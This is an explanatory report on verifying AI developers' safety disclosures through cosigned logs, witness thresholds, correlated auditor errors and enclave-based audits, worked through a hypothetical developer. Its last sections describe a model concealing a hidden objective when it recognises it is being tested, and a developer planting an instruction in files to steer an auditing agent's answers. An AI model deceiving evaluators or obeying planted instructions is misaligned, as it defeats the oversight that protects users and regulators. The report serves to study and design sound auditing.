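Suppose three institutions save Larkmoor's framework on the day it first appears and every Monday after that. They keep the full files, record the hashes in a cosigned log, and compare each new file with the previous one. The table shows which of these steps would expose the September replacement.

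| Step | Exposes the replacement? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the title, version number and cover date | No | Larkmoor left all three unchanged |
| Compare the file's hash with the previous week's | Yes | Any change to the file changes the hash |
| Check the March entry's inclusion proof | Only with the September file | It shows that the March text existed by the date of the cosigned checkpoint |
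| Check the log's consistency proof | No | Adding the September file as a new entry is consistent; the proof only prevents anyone from removing the March one |
| Collect witnesses' cosignatures | No | The witnesses check the log and never open the files |
| Compare the institutions' captures | Yes | They show that Larkmoor's own website served both texts, and date the change to within a week |
| Compare the two full texts | Yes | This is the only step that reveals the change from "will" to "may" |

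The institutions' copies are the main evidence here. If the institutions had logged the hashes but lost the March file, they could prove that Larkmoor had changed its framework but not what it had previously promised. The cosigned log matters if Larkmoor disputes the evidence, because neither Larkmoor nor the institutions could have added an entry in October and dated it March.

None of the steps would show whether Heron's testers found its safeguards adequate, as Larkmoor's system card claims. The institutions would save the card and the witnesses would cosign the log even if the claim were false. But if the testers later contradicted it, Larkmoor could not quietly edit the card and deny having made the claim.

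## Theory: how many witnesses must sign and how shared weaknesses reduce their value

The institutions that saved Larkmoor's framework in the example above were all honest and had working software. A real scheme would have to cope with witnesses that help the developer cheat and with honest witnesses that make mistakes. Its designers can guard against a known number of dishonest witnesses by requiring enough signatures. Mistakes are harder to guard against, because witnesses with similar tools and information tend to make the same ones.

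### How many signatures to require

Suppose a scheme names n witnesses, and readers accept a statement only if at least k of them have signed it. Engineers call this a k-of-n threshold. Up to f of the witnesses may be captured, which means that they sign, or refuse to sign, as the developer wishes. Assume for now that the others never sign a false statement or two conflicting records. The scheme then has to do three things:

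- Reject false statements. The captured witnesses can supply only f signatures, so a false statement fails if k > f.
- Stop two conflicting records from both passing. Any two groups of k signers have at least 2k − n members in common, because only n witnesses are available to fill 2k places. If more than f witnesses are in both groups, at least one of them is honest and would have refused to sign both records. This requires 2k − n > f, or 2k > n + f.
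- Keep working if the captured witnesses refuse to sign. The other n − f witnesses must be able to reach the threshold without them, so k ≤ n − f.

A scheme that stops conflicting records and keeps working therefore needs 2(n − f) ≥ 2k > n + f. This implies n > 3f, so a scheme needs at least 3f + 1 witnesses to withstand f captured ones.

These conditions are standard for computer networks that must tolerate dishonest members. *Asymmetric Distributed Trust* (Cachin and Tackmann, 2019) gives the smallest safe threshold as (n + f + 1)/2, rounded up. *Exploring Adaptive Byzantine Quorum Systems to Improve Latency in the WAN* (2026) uses the same two requirements under the names consistency and availability.

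If two of seven witnesses are captured, the threshold k must be exactly five signatures. Preventing conflicting records requires 2k to be more than 9, so k must be at least 5. Any two groups of five then share at least three witnesses, and since at most two of those are captured, at least one is not. The threshold also can't be higher than 5, because only five witnesses are left to sign if the two captured ones refuse.

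Three witnesses cannot meet all the conditions if one is captured, because the threshold k would have to be at least 3 and at most 2. Suppose witnesses A and B are honest and C is captured. If k is 2, a dishonest log operator can show A a log with Larkmoor's March text and B a log with the September text in its place. C signs both, so each version has two signatures. If k is 3, C can block every record by refusing to sign.

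| Witnesses (n) | Captured witnesses the scheme can withstand (f) | Signatures required (k) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 15 | 4 | 10 or 11 |

Niels Möller worked out the same thresholds for log witnesses in a 2023 post to the mailing list of Sigsum, a logging project. Möller noted that a five-of-eight rule can withstand only one captured witness, and that a scheme needs at least four witnesses to have any redundancy.

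Requiring only a simple majority of witnesses to sign gives weak protection against conflicting logs. With 15 witnesses and a threshold of eight, one captured witness is enough to get two conflicting logs accepted. The operator shows one log to seven honest witnesses and the other to the remaining seven, and the captured witness signs both, giving each log eight signatures. Raising the threshold to ten would let the scheme withstand four captured witnesses without increasing the total number of witnesses.

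Signatures from two out of three witnesses can still be enough when nobody can show the witnesses different versions. If all three check the hash of a single file that the reader already has, the scheme only has to reject false statements and keep working, which 2f + 1 witnesses can do.

### Witnesses that fail together

A plain threshold treats every group of f witnesses as equally likely to fail. Suppose witnesses A, B and C depend on grants from one foundation, D and E use the same hosting company, and F and G have no such ties. The scheme uses the five-of-seven rule because its designers expect at most two captured witnesses. If Larkmoor gains influence over the foundation, it captures three at once. A, B, C, D and E can then sign one record while A, B, C, F and G sign a conflicting one. The three captured witnesses could also refuse to sign anything, leaving only four, which is too few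 to meet the threshold.

Cachin and Tackmann describe a more flexible rule, which starts from a list of the sets of witnesses that could fail together. Here the sets are {A, B, C}, {D, E}, {F} and {G}. A workable rule exists only if no three sets together include every witness, which is true here. Readers could accept a record once every witness outside one of the sets has signed it, so D, E, F and G would be enough if the foundation's three witnesses refused to sign. Any two groups of signers that satisfy this rule share at least two whole sets, so if only one set is captured, the groups still have an honest witness in common.

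A plain threshold would need ten witnesses to withstand the capture of three, while this rule needs seven. But the rule works only if its designers know about all the ties. If F also turned out to depend on the foundation, the sets would be {A, B, C, F}, {D, E} and {G}. Together, these three sets include every witness, so no rule could meet all the conditions. The 15 ArmoredWitness devices, all from one team, form a single set, so no threshold among them would protect readers from a flaw in their software.

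Readers may also want to choose their own witnesses. A Chinese university and a Californian regulator, for example, might not trust the same organizations. In Cachin and Tackmann's terms, any two readers' groups of signers must then share at least one witness that both readers are right to trust. The need for overlap has caused trouble in Ripple, a cryptocurrency network in which each computer that checks transactions has its own list of others it trusts. Early work suggested that any two lists needed to overlap by 20%. Later analyses raised the figure to more than 40% and then to 90%, and one found that the network could stall unless the lists were nearly identical. A disclosure scheme would probably do better to publish one list of witnesses for all readers.

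### Approval by several, alarm by one

Requiring k witnesses to sign makes it hard for a false approval to pass, but if warnings also need k signatures, one honest witness will struggle to warn readers. A scheme can avoid this by requiring k witnesses to approve a disclosure but letting any one of them issue a warning.

Safety engineers have long used similar designs. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes a railway system near Gothenburg, Sweden, in which two separately written programs controlled the signals. If the programs gave different results, the signals turned red.

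An alarm of this kind works as long as one honest witness notices the problem, even if the developer has captured all the others. The drawback is false alarms. If each of seven witnesses wrongly objects to 2% of sound disclosures, and they do so independently, at least one will object to 1 − 0.98⁷, or about 13%, of them. A witness with a grudge, or one secretly working for a competitor, could raise alarms at will. Requiring a second witness to support each alarm would cut the rate from 13% to 0.8%, but then two honest witnesses would have to notice a real problem.

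What a single alarm can trigger should depend on the evidence behind it. Two conflicting checkpoints with the same operator's signature prove that something is wrong, and anyone can verify them, so there is little risk in letting one witness act on them. An assessor's opinion that Heron's tests were too short is harder to verify. If it could stop a release, every assessor would have a veto, so such an alarm should perhaps only trigger publication of the objection and a reply from the developer. Ghanem and Al-Bander also want auditors to report their rate of false alarms alongside the share of faults they detect, since an auditor could detect every fault by objecting to everything.

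Both calculations change if witnesses tend to err together. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on the reliability of systems of AI agents, proves that if two components' failures are positively correlated, treating them as independent overestimates the chance that at least one fails and underestimates the chance that both do. For the seven witnesses, fewer than 13% of sound disclosures would set off a false alarm, but the chance that all seven miss a real fault would be higher.

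### Honest mistakes

Suppose that five honest assessors examine Larkmoor's claim that Heron's safeguards are adequate, and that the claim passes if three of them sign it. The claim is false, and each assessor has a 10% chance of missing the fault. If they err independently, the chances that the claim passes are:

- Exactly three miss the fault: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.81%
- Exactly four miss it: 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.045%
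- All five miss it: 0.1⁵ = 0.001%

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose three and four assessors, respectively, from five. The total is 0.86%, so the panel is more than ten times as reliable as one assessor.

Now suppose that half of each assessor's misses have one shared cause. For instance, all five may rely on the same test log from Larkmoor, and 5% of the time the fault doesn't show up in the log, so they all miss it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Each assessor still misses 10% of faults overall, so if q is the chance of missing one in the other 95% of cases, then 0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10, and q is about 5.3%. Three or more assessors independently miss the fault in 0.135% of those cases. The claim therefore passes with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00135, or 5.1%, which is six times the figure for independent assessors.

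Because of the shared cause, adding assessors would hardly help. Requiring five signatures from nine assessors would lower the probability of a wrong approval only from 5.1% to 5.0%. If the assessors erred independently, the same change would lower it from 0.86% to 0.09%.

The beta factor is the share of misses that come from common causes, and here it is 0.5. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, an international safety standard for electronic systems gives an expected range of about 0.005 to 0.05 for components with different designs. At 0.05, the five assessors would wrongly approve the claim 1.2% of the time.

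### The effective number of witnesses

A more general measure starts from the correlation between witnesses' misses, written ρ. It is 0 if their misses are unrelated and 1 if they always miss the same faults. A formula from survey sampling then gives the number of fully independent witnesses that would provide the same information:

Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Witnesses | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.4 |
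|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 7 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| 15 | 15 | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 2.5 |

The effective number of witnesses cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many sign. In the example with the misleading test log, ρ is 0.47, so the five assessors are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones.

The formula assumes that every pair of witnesses is about equally correlated. It also measures how much adding witnesses reduces the random error in their average, which is different from the chance that a false claim passes.

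### Nine AI judges and 27 programs

Nobody has measured the correlation between witnesses of AI disclosures. The closest evidence comes from AI models used as judges, and it applies directly to any witness that uses a model to compare documents or grade test results.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models amounted to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes.

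The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% by voting. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. A unanimous panel of AI witnesses might therefore deserve much less confidence than it seems to.

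Using judges from different developers helped very little. The average correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different ones, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different developers. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven developers, the effective number of judges fell to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

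Two other studies found much the same. *SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling data for online shops, found that 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes, although the panel outperformed each of its members. In *RoPoLL* (2026), the average correlation between 13 AI judges ranged from 0.49 to 0.71 across datasets, which would limit a panel of any size to the equivalent of between 1.4 and 2 independent votes.

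These were short classification and rating tasks, and auditing a company may be quite different. Kohli also notes that the majority label is not always correct when people disagree. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, but the comparison is rough because the estimate drew answers at random from the pooled labels instead of following individuals. Still, the results are a reason to be cautious about Zhu's checks on the document study. In those checks, Claude models reviewed the work of another Claude model, so some of their agreement may have come from shared errors.

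The same problem can arise without any shared tools. Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities separately write 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million more.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the rest were right on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 126 would be expected if their failures were independent. On two of the tests, eight programs failed. Common faults appeared at both universities, so having some of the programmers on opposite sides of the country did not prevent them.

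Knight and Leveson traced several of the shared faults to the difficulty of the problem. Some students forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in more than one order. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. The specification did not cause these errors. Similarly, five careful assessors who had never met could all misread an awkward sentence in a safety framework.

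Knight and Leveson tested only one problem, the programs were short, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. They concluded that systems with several versions may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, but they did not conclude that such systems are useless. Their result is relevant again because AI makes it easy to write many versions of the same program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out.

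### Grading an auditor's independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on each of three questions, whereas professional codes usually treat independence as a yes-or-no matter of people and money. They designed the scale for audits where the auditor, the audited system or both are AI agents, but most of it also suits assessors of AI disclosures.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What does the auditor share with the audited system? | Who could falsify the evidence unnoticed? |
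|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The audited party | The same AI model, tools and hosting | The audited system, which describes its own behaviour |
| 1 | The same organization, through another team | Tools, safeguards or hosting, with a different version of the model | The company that keeps the logs |
| 2 | An outside firm, paid by the audited party | At most a cloud provider | The company, but only before it commits the records to a witnessed log |
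| 3 | A body that someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI components, and a separate route to the data | Only someone who can break the secure hardware that produced the records |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that a developer seeking an undeserved good report needs to exploit only one weakness, whether a captured auditor, a shared blind spot or evidence it can alter. An auditor that does not disclose its AI models and tools gets at most 1 on the middle question, because unknown ties do not count as independence.

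Suppose Larkmoor paid Heron's outside testers, who graded Heron's answers with an older Larkmoor model and relied on logs that Larkmoor could edit. They would get grades of 2, 1 and 1, for an overall grade of 1. If a regulator had appointed them instead, the first grade would rise to 3, but the overall grade would still be 1. An auditor under the Illinois law could get at most 2 overall, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Experts appointed by the European Commission could get a 3 for control, but would still need good evidence.

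The weakest-link rule, which uses the lowest of the three grades as the overall grade, discards useful information. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's numerical model, an internal team with different AI tools and excellent evidence (grades 1, 3 and 3) reports 51.6% of the faults in its worst category. An audit with grade 2 on all three questions has a higher overall grade but reports 45.8%. Averaging the grades would be worse, since a high grade on one question can hide a zero on another. Across all 64 combinations of grades, the average overstated the worst-case result 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the lowest grade and 16% for the product of the grades. Ghanem and Al-Bander still prefer the lowest grade to the product, partly because it is easier to read.

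These percentages come from assumed parameters, not from measurements of real audits. For example, Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it finds and an outside firm 90%. They also assume that when an auditor uses the same AI model as the system it audits, shared causes account for 90% of its misses. When they varied the assumptions, higher grades still generally went with better results, but the figures changed a lot. A typical internal audit reports 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see in their main calculation, and between 2.0% and 15.7% under other plausible values. The model also includes no penalty for false findings, so more auditing always looks better.

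### Why pairwise correlation is not enough

Ghanem and Al-Bander took one parameter from data. They rounded Kohli's result to two effective votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. If each reviewer misses 10% of faults and the correlation comes entirely from shared causes, 4.6% of faults will escape every reviewer, however many there are. Two independent reviewers would miss only 1%. Adding one reviewer who shares no weaknesses with the first would therefore reduce missed faults more than adding any number of similar ones.

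Taiko Toeda, who replicated the calculations, objected that the correlation between pairs of reviewers does not determine this 4.6% floor. The reviewers might instead agree because some faults are harder to spot than others, and Toeda's model fits the same data without any floor. Ghanem and Al-Bander accepted the objection and now describe 4.6% as the highest floor the data allow. The table gives the share of faults that every reviewer misses under each explanation.

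| Reviewers | Shared cause | Faults of varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| 2 | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | 4.64% | 0.94% |

The explanations give the same results for one or two reviewers and differ only for three or more, so knowing how often pairs of reviewers err together is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

The choice between them also affects the five assessors of Heron. Suppose that they still miss 10% of faults each, with the same correlation of 0.47, but that this correlation comes from differences in difficulty. (The figures below draw each fault's chance of being missed from a beta distribution with parameters 1/9 and 1.)

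| Why the assessors err together | Three or more miss the fault, so the claim passes | All five miss it, so nobody raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| They don't; their errors are independent | 0.86% | 0.001% |
| One shared cause | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Faults of varying difficulty | 8.2% | 2.2% |

If assessors agree because of a shared cause, letting any one of them raise an alarm barely helps, because either nearly everyone sees the fault or nobody does. If they agree because of how hard the fault is to see, the approval rule is less safe than under a shared cause, but a single alarm is much more useful. Designers who don't know why their assessors agree therefore have a good reason to allow individual alarms as well as require several approvals.

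Other evidence supports Toeda's point about pairs. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proved that groups of three or more models can have the same individual error rates and pairwise correlations but differ in how often all their members fail together. Chen then gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems (5.2%), compared with the roughly 2% predicted by standard statistical models based on pairwise correlation. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but the result suggests that a large panel can fail together more often than its pairwise correlations imply.

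Finding out how often witnesses fail together would require a direct test. A tester could plant known changes in a set of safety frameworks, or known faults in a model, and count how many witnesses miss each one. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose such an experiment for AI auditors. The tester has to know where the changes or faults are, because any that every witness misses would otherwise never appear in the results.

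Even this would not establish independence for very rare faults. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) calculates that a correlation of just 0.01 limits the benefit of a second checker to a factor of about 100. If each checker misses one case in 100,000, two independent checkers would be 100,000 times as reliable as one, so the slight correlation removes almost all of the expected gain. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence in systems that must be extremely reliable. Witnesses of AI disclosures will probably miss faults much more often than once in 100,000 cases, so planted changes could still reveal their most serious shared weaknesses.

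### What witnesses of AI disclosures could share

A scheme can look for obvious common causes before it measures anything. Different ones damage different statements.

| Shared by several witnesses | How they could fail together | Statements most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | It presses them to approve, or stops paying them | Accuracy and conduct; later records of publication if the money runs out |
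| Evidence from the developer | They all believe the same misleading record | Accuracy and conduct |
| AI model | It misreads the same clause or misgrades the same test | Change, when they judge whether it is material; accuracy |
| Capture route | The developer recognizes their servers, or their software cuts off the same long file | Publication and sameness |
| Jurisdiction | One law or court order silences them or restricts their access | Potentially all five |

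A shared funder matters least when witnesses attest to publication, since anyone with a copy of the file can expose a false statement. Statements about accuracy and conduct depend much more on judgment and private evidence, so they are more vulnerable to pressure. Experiments have tested how far payment biases auditors' judgment.

Evidence from the developer may be the hardest to avoid, because only Larkmoor has the full records of Heron's tests. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026), a paper on groups of AI agents that vote on decisions, points out that threshold rules cover whether members follow the voting procedure, not whether their judgments rest on the same evidence. Even different AI models can fail together if they all read the same faulty records. Five assessors who received only Larkmoor's summary could therefore meet every condition on k, n and f and still approve a false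 claim.

Assessors can reduce this risk by forming their own view before they read the developer's. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) similarly argues that when AI agents write software, having a second agent write tests reduces shared errors only if it doesn't pick up the first agent's misunderstanding by reading its code, reasoning or tests. Heron's assessors could decide which tests would show that the safeguards were adequate before looking at what Larkmoor had done. At least one of them should also work from raw records instead of a summary.

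Witnesses can hash files and compare texts without AI models. A model's errors matter when witnesses use it to judge whether a change, such as "will" to "may", is material. Even models from different developers make many of the same errors, so at least one witness should have a person read the changed passages.

The ways in which witnesses could be captured are easier to vary. This variety makes witnesses less likely to fail together, and it also helps them detect a split view.

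Jurisdiction is more of a problem for assessors than for the witnesses who record publication. Anyone in any country can save a copy of a public framework, so a scheme could easily spread those witnesses over several legal systems. Assessors need access to private evidence, and a legal right to that access comes from a particular government. All the auditors of a company covered by the Illinois law would rely on the same statute, and if the legislature repealed it or a court struck it down, they would all lose their right of access at the same time.

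## Prototypes: checking confidential evidence inside secure hardware

Witnesses can sign a hash of Larkmoor's system card, but the evidence behind its claim about Heron's safeguards is secret. Larkmoor has the model and the test logs, the testers have the questions, and both have good reasons not to share. Someone who obtained Heron's weights could run their own copy, and if the questions leaked into training data, later models could score well just because they had been trained on them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong signs of such leaks in about half of 31 models.

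To test a model, either the tester or the developer usually has to risk revealing secrets to the other. Testers who use a model through the developer's service reveal their questions to the developer, and testers who want to run the model themselves need the weights, which developers rarely hand over. Researchers have built prototypes in which both sides send their secrets to secure hardware that releases only the result.

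### How hardware vouches for a program

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor that can prove which program it ran without revealing the data. Phones use enclaves to protect biometric logins, according to *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), and cloud companies rent out larger ones. Whoever hosts an enclave can switch it off but can't read its memory, which the chip encrypts with a temporary key.

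The proof, called remote attestation, works as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip, from which the chip derives a signing key. It also publishes a certificate confirming that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. When the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it.
3. The chip signs a report with these hashes, a random number from the outside party and a public key newly created inside the enclave.
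4. The outside party checks the signature, uses the random number to confirm that the report is new, and compares the hashes with those of the software it expected.
5. If everything matches, the outside party encrypts its secret so that only this enclave can read it.

The hashes are useful only if outsiders know what software they stand for. Ideally, anyone can rebuild the software from its public source code and get the same hashes. One honest person who gets a different hash can then expose a substitution.

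Outsiders still have to trust the chip manufacturer, because the innermost software is closed and a leaked signing key would allow forgeries. Trask and colleagues say the main assumption is that the manufacturer and the cloud company do not collude.

### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) applies this to safety benchmarks. After checking an enclave's attestation, the auditor sends it the encrypted test code and questions, and the developer sends it the encrypted model. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can interfere with the measurements, and produces one overall result. The hardware then signs a statement linking the hashes of the model and the test to the result. The enclave publishes the signed statement in a public log and shuts down.

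Anyone can check the signature and confirm that a model with a particular hash got that result on a test with a particular hash. They can't see the questions, so they have to rely on the auditor for the questions' quality. The published pseudocode leaves the result out of the signed data, although the text includes it. A real system would need to fix this, because otherwise someone could attach a different score to a valid signature.

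In a further stage, the developer runs the model that customers use in another enclave, which stops if the model's hash doesn't match the audited model's. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the audit.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the system on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, using enclaves in Amazon's cloud. These enclaves had limited memory and could not use a graphics processor (GPU), the usual hardware for running AI models, so the researchers had to compress the model to 4-bit numbers. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries) and ToxicChat (conversations that may provoke toxic replies).

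| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, uncompressed model, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| XSum similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same kind of processor without one, and about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 matches the ordinary processor's cost relative to the GPU. The enclave had no clear effect on the scores, but the compressed model did worse than the uncompressed one on MMLU and XSum, so an audit of a compressed Heron might not hold for the full version. An optional first stage certifies that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that they behave alike.

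Newer hardware has removed most of the slowdown. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports tests by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters. Running the model in enclaves across eight GPUs added 6.7% to the running time in ordinary use, and 33.4% when evaluators also recorded its internal activity. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which sells the enclave service that Pour Demain used.

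### Google's pilot with a proprietary model

The 2025 prototype had no real secrets to protect, because the Llama weights and all three benchmarks were already public. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a trial with real secrets to protect. Outsiders tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from an older generation, in a GPU enclave on Google's cloud.

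The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used unreleased questions from the AILuminate benchmark on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own questions about harmful content. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the replies, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the coordinating software. An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the British institute, used only public material.

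The protection had gaps. Hidden code inside an enclave could copy the questions out, so the design allows a developer to conceal code only if that code uses approved functions that can't send data anywhere. Rewriting Gemini's code to meet this rule was too much work for the pilot, so some of it remained uninspected, which AVERI knew and accepted. Google, the company under test, also supplied both the model and the cloud, and its own services signed and verified the attestation report, which was part of the check on the hardware.

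Trask and colleagues wrote their technical report with co-authors from Google and AVERI, and published no scores from either test. The pilot showed that two organizations could protect their secrets from each other under these conditions, but it did not support any statement in a system card. No leading developer is known to have used an enclave to back a published safety claim.

Developers use or study enclaves for privacy. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes how Meta uses enclaves to process WhatsApp messages without reading them, and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sketches a system that would protect both customers' data and the model. For evaluations, Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review had become a bigger obstacle than computing cost.

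### Agentic Witnessing

Outsiders can't learn from a benchmark what Larkmoor's contract with its testers required. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) proposes putting an AI agent in an enclave to read private files and answer questions about them. Rowstron works at ARIA, a British government research agency.

If Larkmoor used the system, it would first hash every file and give the agent a signed list of the hashes. It would also limit the number of questions, for example to 40. An outside questioner would check the enclave's attestation and then ask the agent questions. The agent can list, search and read the files, but it stops if a file no longer matches its hash. It can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", without explanation.

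Larkmoor and the agent each keep a running hash of their exchange:

Hᵢ = H(Hᵢ₋₁ ‖ qᵢ ‖ aᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, qᵢ is the agent's latest request and aᵢ is what it received. The first hash in the chain covers the list of files, and both sides sign the final hash. Neither side can later change a file or a request without changing that final hash. The questioner receives a signed answer. The agent's full reasoning goes into a record that only Larkmoor can decrypt, although a court could demand it.

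The restricted answers limit what the questioner can extract. Each answer is one of four options and conveys at most two bits, so 40 questions yield at most 80 bits. That is too little to recover a 256-bit encryption key, but Larkmoor would also have to limit the number of sessions, since four sessions could reveal up to 320 bits.

Rowstron tested the agent on the code behind 21 computer science papers. It judged that the code fully implemented the paper in 18 cases, partly in two and not at all in one. When Rowstron paired each codebase with a randomly chosen wrong paper, the agent answered no all 21 times. That control was fairly easy, since the wrong papers described different software. The agent also noticed that an early draft of Rowstron's own paper described limits on questions that the code did not yet implement, which is a better sign. Audits of the 21 codebases took between 20 and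 85 minutes each.

The agent was less consistent on matters of judgment. Three more questions, on whether the code was complete, well made and cryptographically correct, had nothing to do with the paper, but 18 of the 63 answers (29%) changed when Rowstron swapped the papers. (Rowstron reports under 20%, which fits only if the total includes all five questions.) The agent also called one codebase complete, although a second AI tool found its source files empty. Both tools used Google's Gemini models, so they may both have missed other faults.

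These experiments tested the agent's judgment but not the hardware. Rowstron simulated the enclave and its attestation on an ordinary processor, and the agent sent material from the files to a Gemini model outside the enclave. A small model inside the enclave would keep the files private but would probably make more mistakes.

Larkmoor could also hide an instruction in a file for the agent to answer "true". The signed record would preserve evidence of this, but Larkmoor would hold the only readable copy. The questioner could ask whether the files contained such instructions, but would have to rely on the same agent for the answer.

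### What the certificates would prove about Heron

| | Attestable Audits | Agentic Witnessing |
|---|---|---|
| What it could show | A model with this hash got this score on this test | The agent gave this answer after reading these files |
| Is it the model customers use? | Only if Larkmoor also serves Heron from an enclave | Only as far as Larkmoor's files reveal it |
| Was the test a good one? | Not shown | The agent could give an opinion |
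| Were the records complete? | Other tests may exist | Larkmoor chooses the files |
| Whom must outsiders trust? | The chip maker, and the auditor for the questions | The chip maker, and the AI model's provider if it runs outside |

Agentic Witnessing would be more useful for the disputed sentence in Heron's system card. A questioner could ask whether the testers' report called the safeguards adequate, and a "false" would expose Larkmoor without making the report public. But if Larkmoor supplied only a favourable draft instead of that report, the agent could honestly answer "true". If Larkmoor logged a hash of each record when it was created, an auditor could notice that a logged record was missing, but could not detect records that Larkmoor never logged.

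Developers can also report benchmark results selectively. Trask and colleagues cite a leading developer that tested 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking site and published the best score. A certificate for the best version would be genuine despite this selection.

Checking that the deployed model is the one that was tested is possible in principle but not yet routine. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that neither Google's nor Amazon's main service for running AI models offered customers this kind of attestation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that comparing hashes across training, testing and deployment was one to four years away, and reported that it was unclear whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough.

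Outsiders who distrust one chip maker could repeat the audit on another's hardware. Schnabl and colleagues note that this makes the result harder to fake but the secrets easier to steal, because a flaw in any one of the enclaves could leak them. In their prototype, Amazon was both the cloud company and the hardware vendor, so it could have compromised the audit without anyone else's help. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the nonprofit AI research institute MIRI, proposes a design that relies on guarded and inspected facilities instead of chips trusted by both sides.

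### When good behaviour proves little

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that tests of a model's behaviour cannot establish that it has no hidden objectives. A model that conceals an objective during testing can give exactly the same answers as a model that has none. Running the tests inside a perfect enclave would not solve this problem.

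Suppose assessors think there is a 10% chance that Heron has a hidden objective, and that their test would expose one 30% of the time. If Heron passes, the chance falls only to 7.2% (0.07 / 0.97). If Heron could recognize the test and conceal the objective perfectly, the chance would stay at 10%. An enclave could stop Larkmoor from training Heron on the questions, but Heron could still recognize that it was being tested.

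The argument does not apply to every safety claim. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are adequate for measuring bias or showing that a model has a particular ability. An enclave could provide good evidence that Heron refused 98% of a fixed set of dangerous requests, but much weaker evidence that it would never try to deceive its users.

Seth and Sankarapu's claim about what governance "demands" is less convincing. SB 53 requires developers to summarize their risk assessments, and Seth and Sankarapu infer that a meaningful summary would require evidence that the model has no hidden objectives. They compared 21 laws, guidelines and other governance texts, but checked only four against the original wording.

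They propose that evaluators also examine the model's internals inside an enclave, with pass marks set in advance and the result published whether or not the model passes. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that checks a model's internal activity for signs of, for example, deception. In one study they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Evaluators would also alter parts of the internal activity to see what changed, and compare the model before and after safety training.

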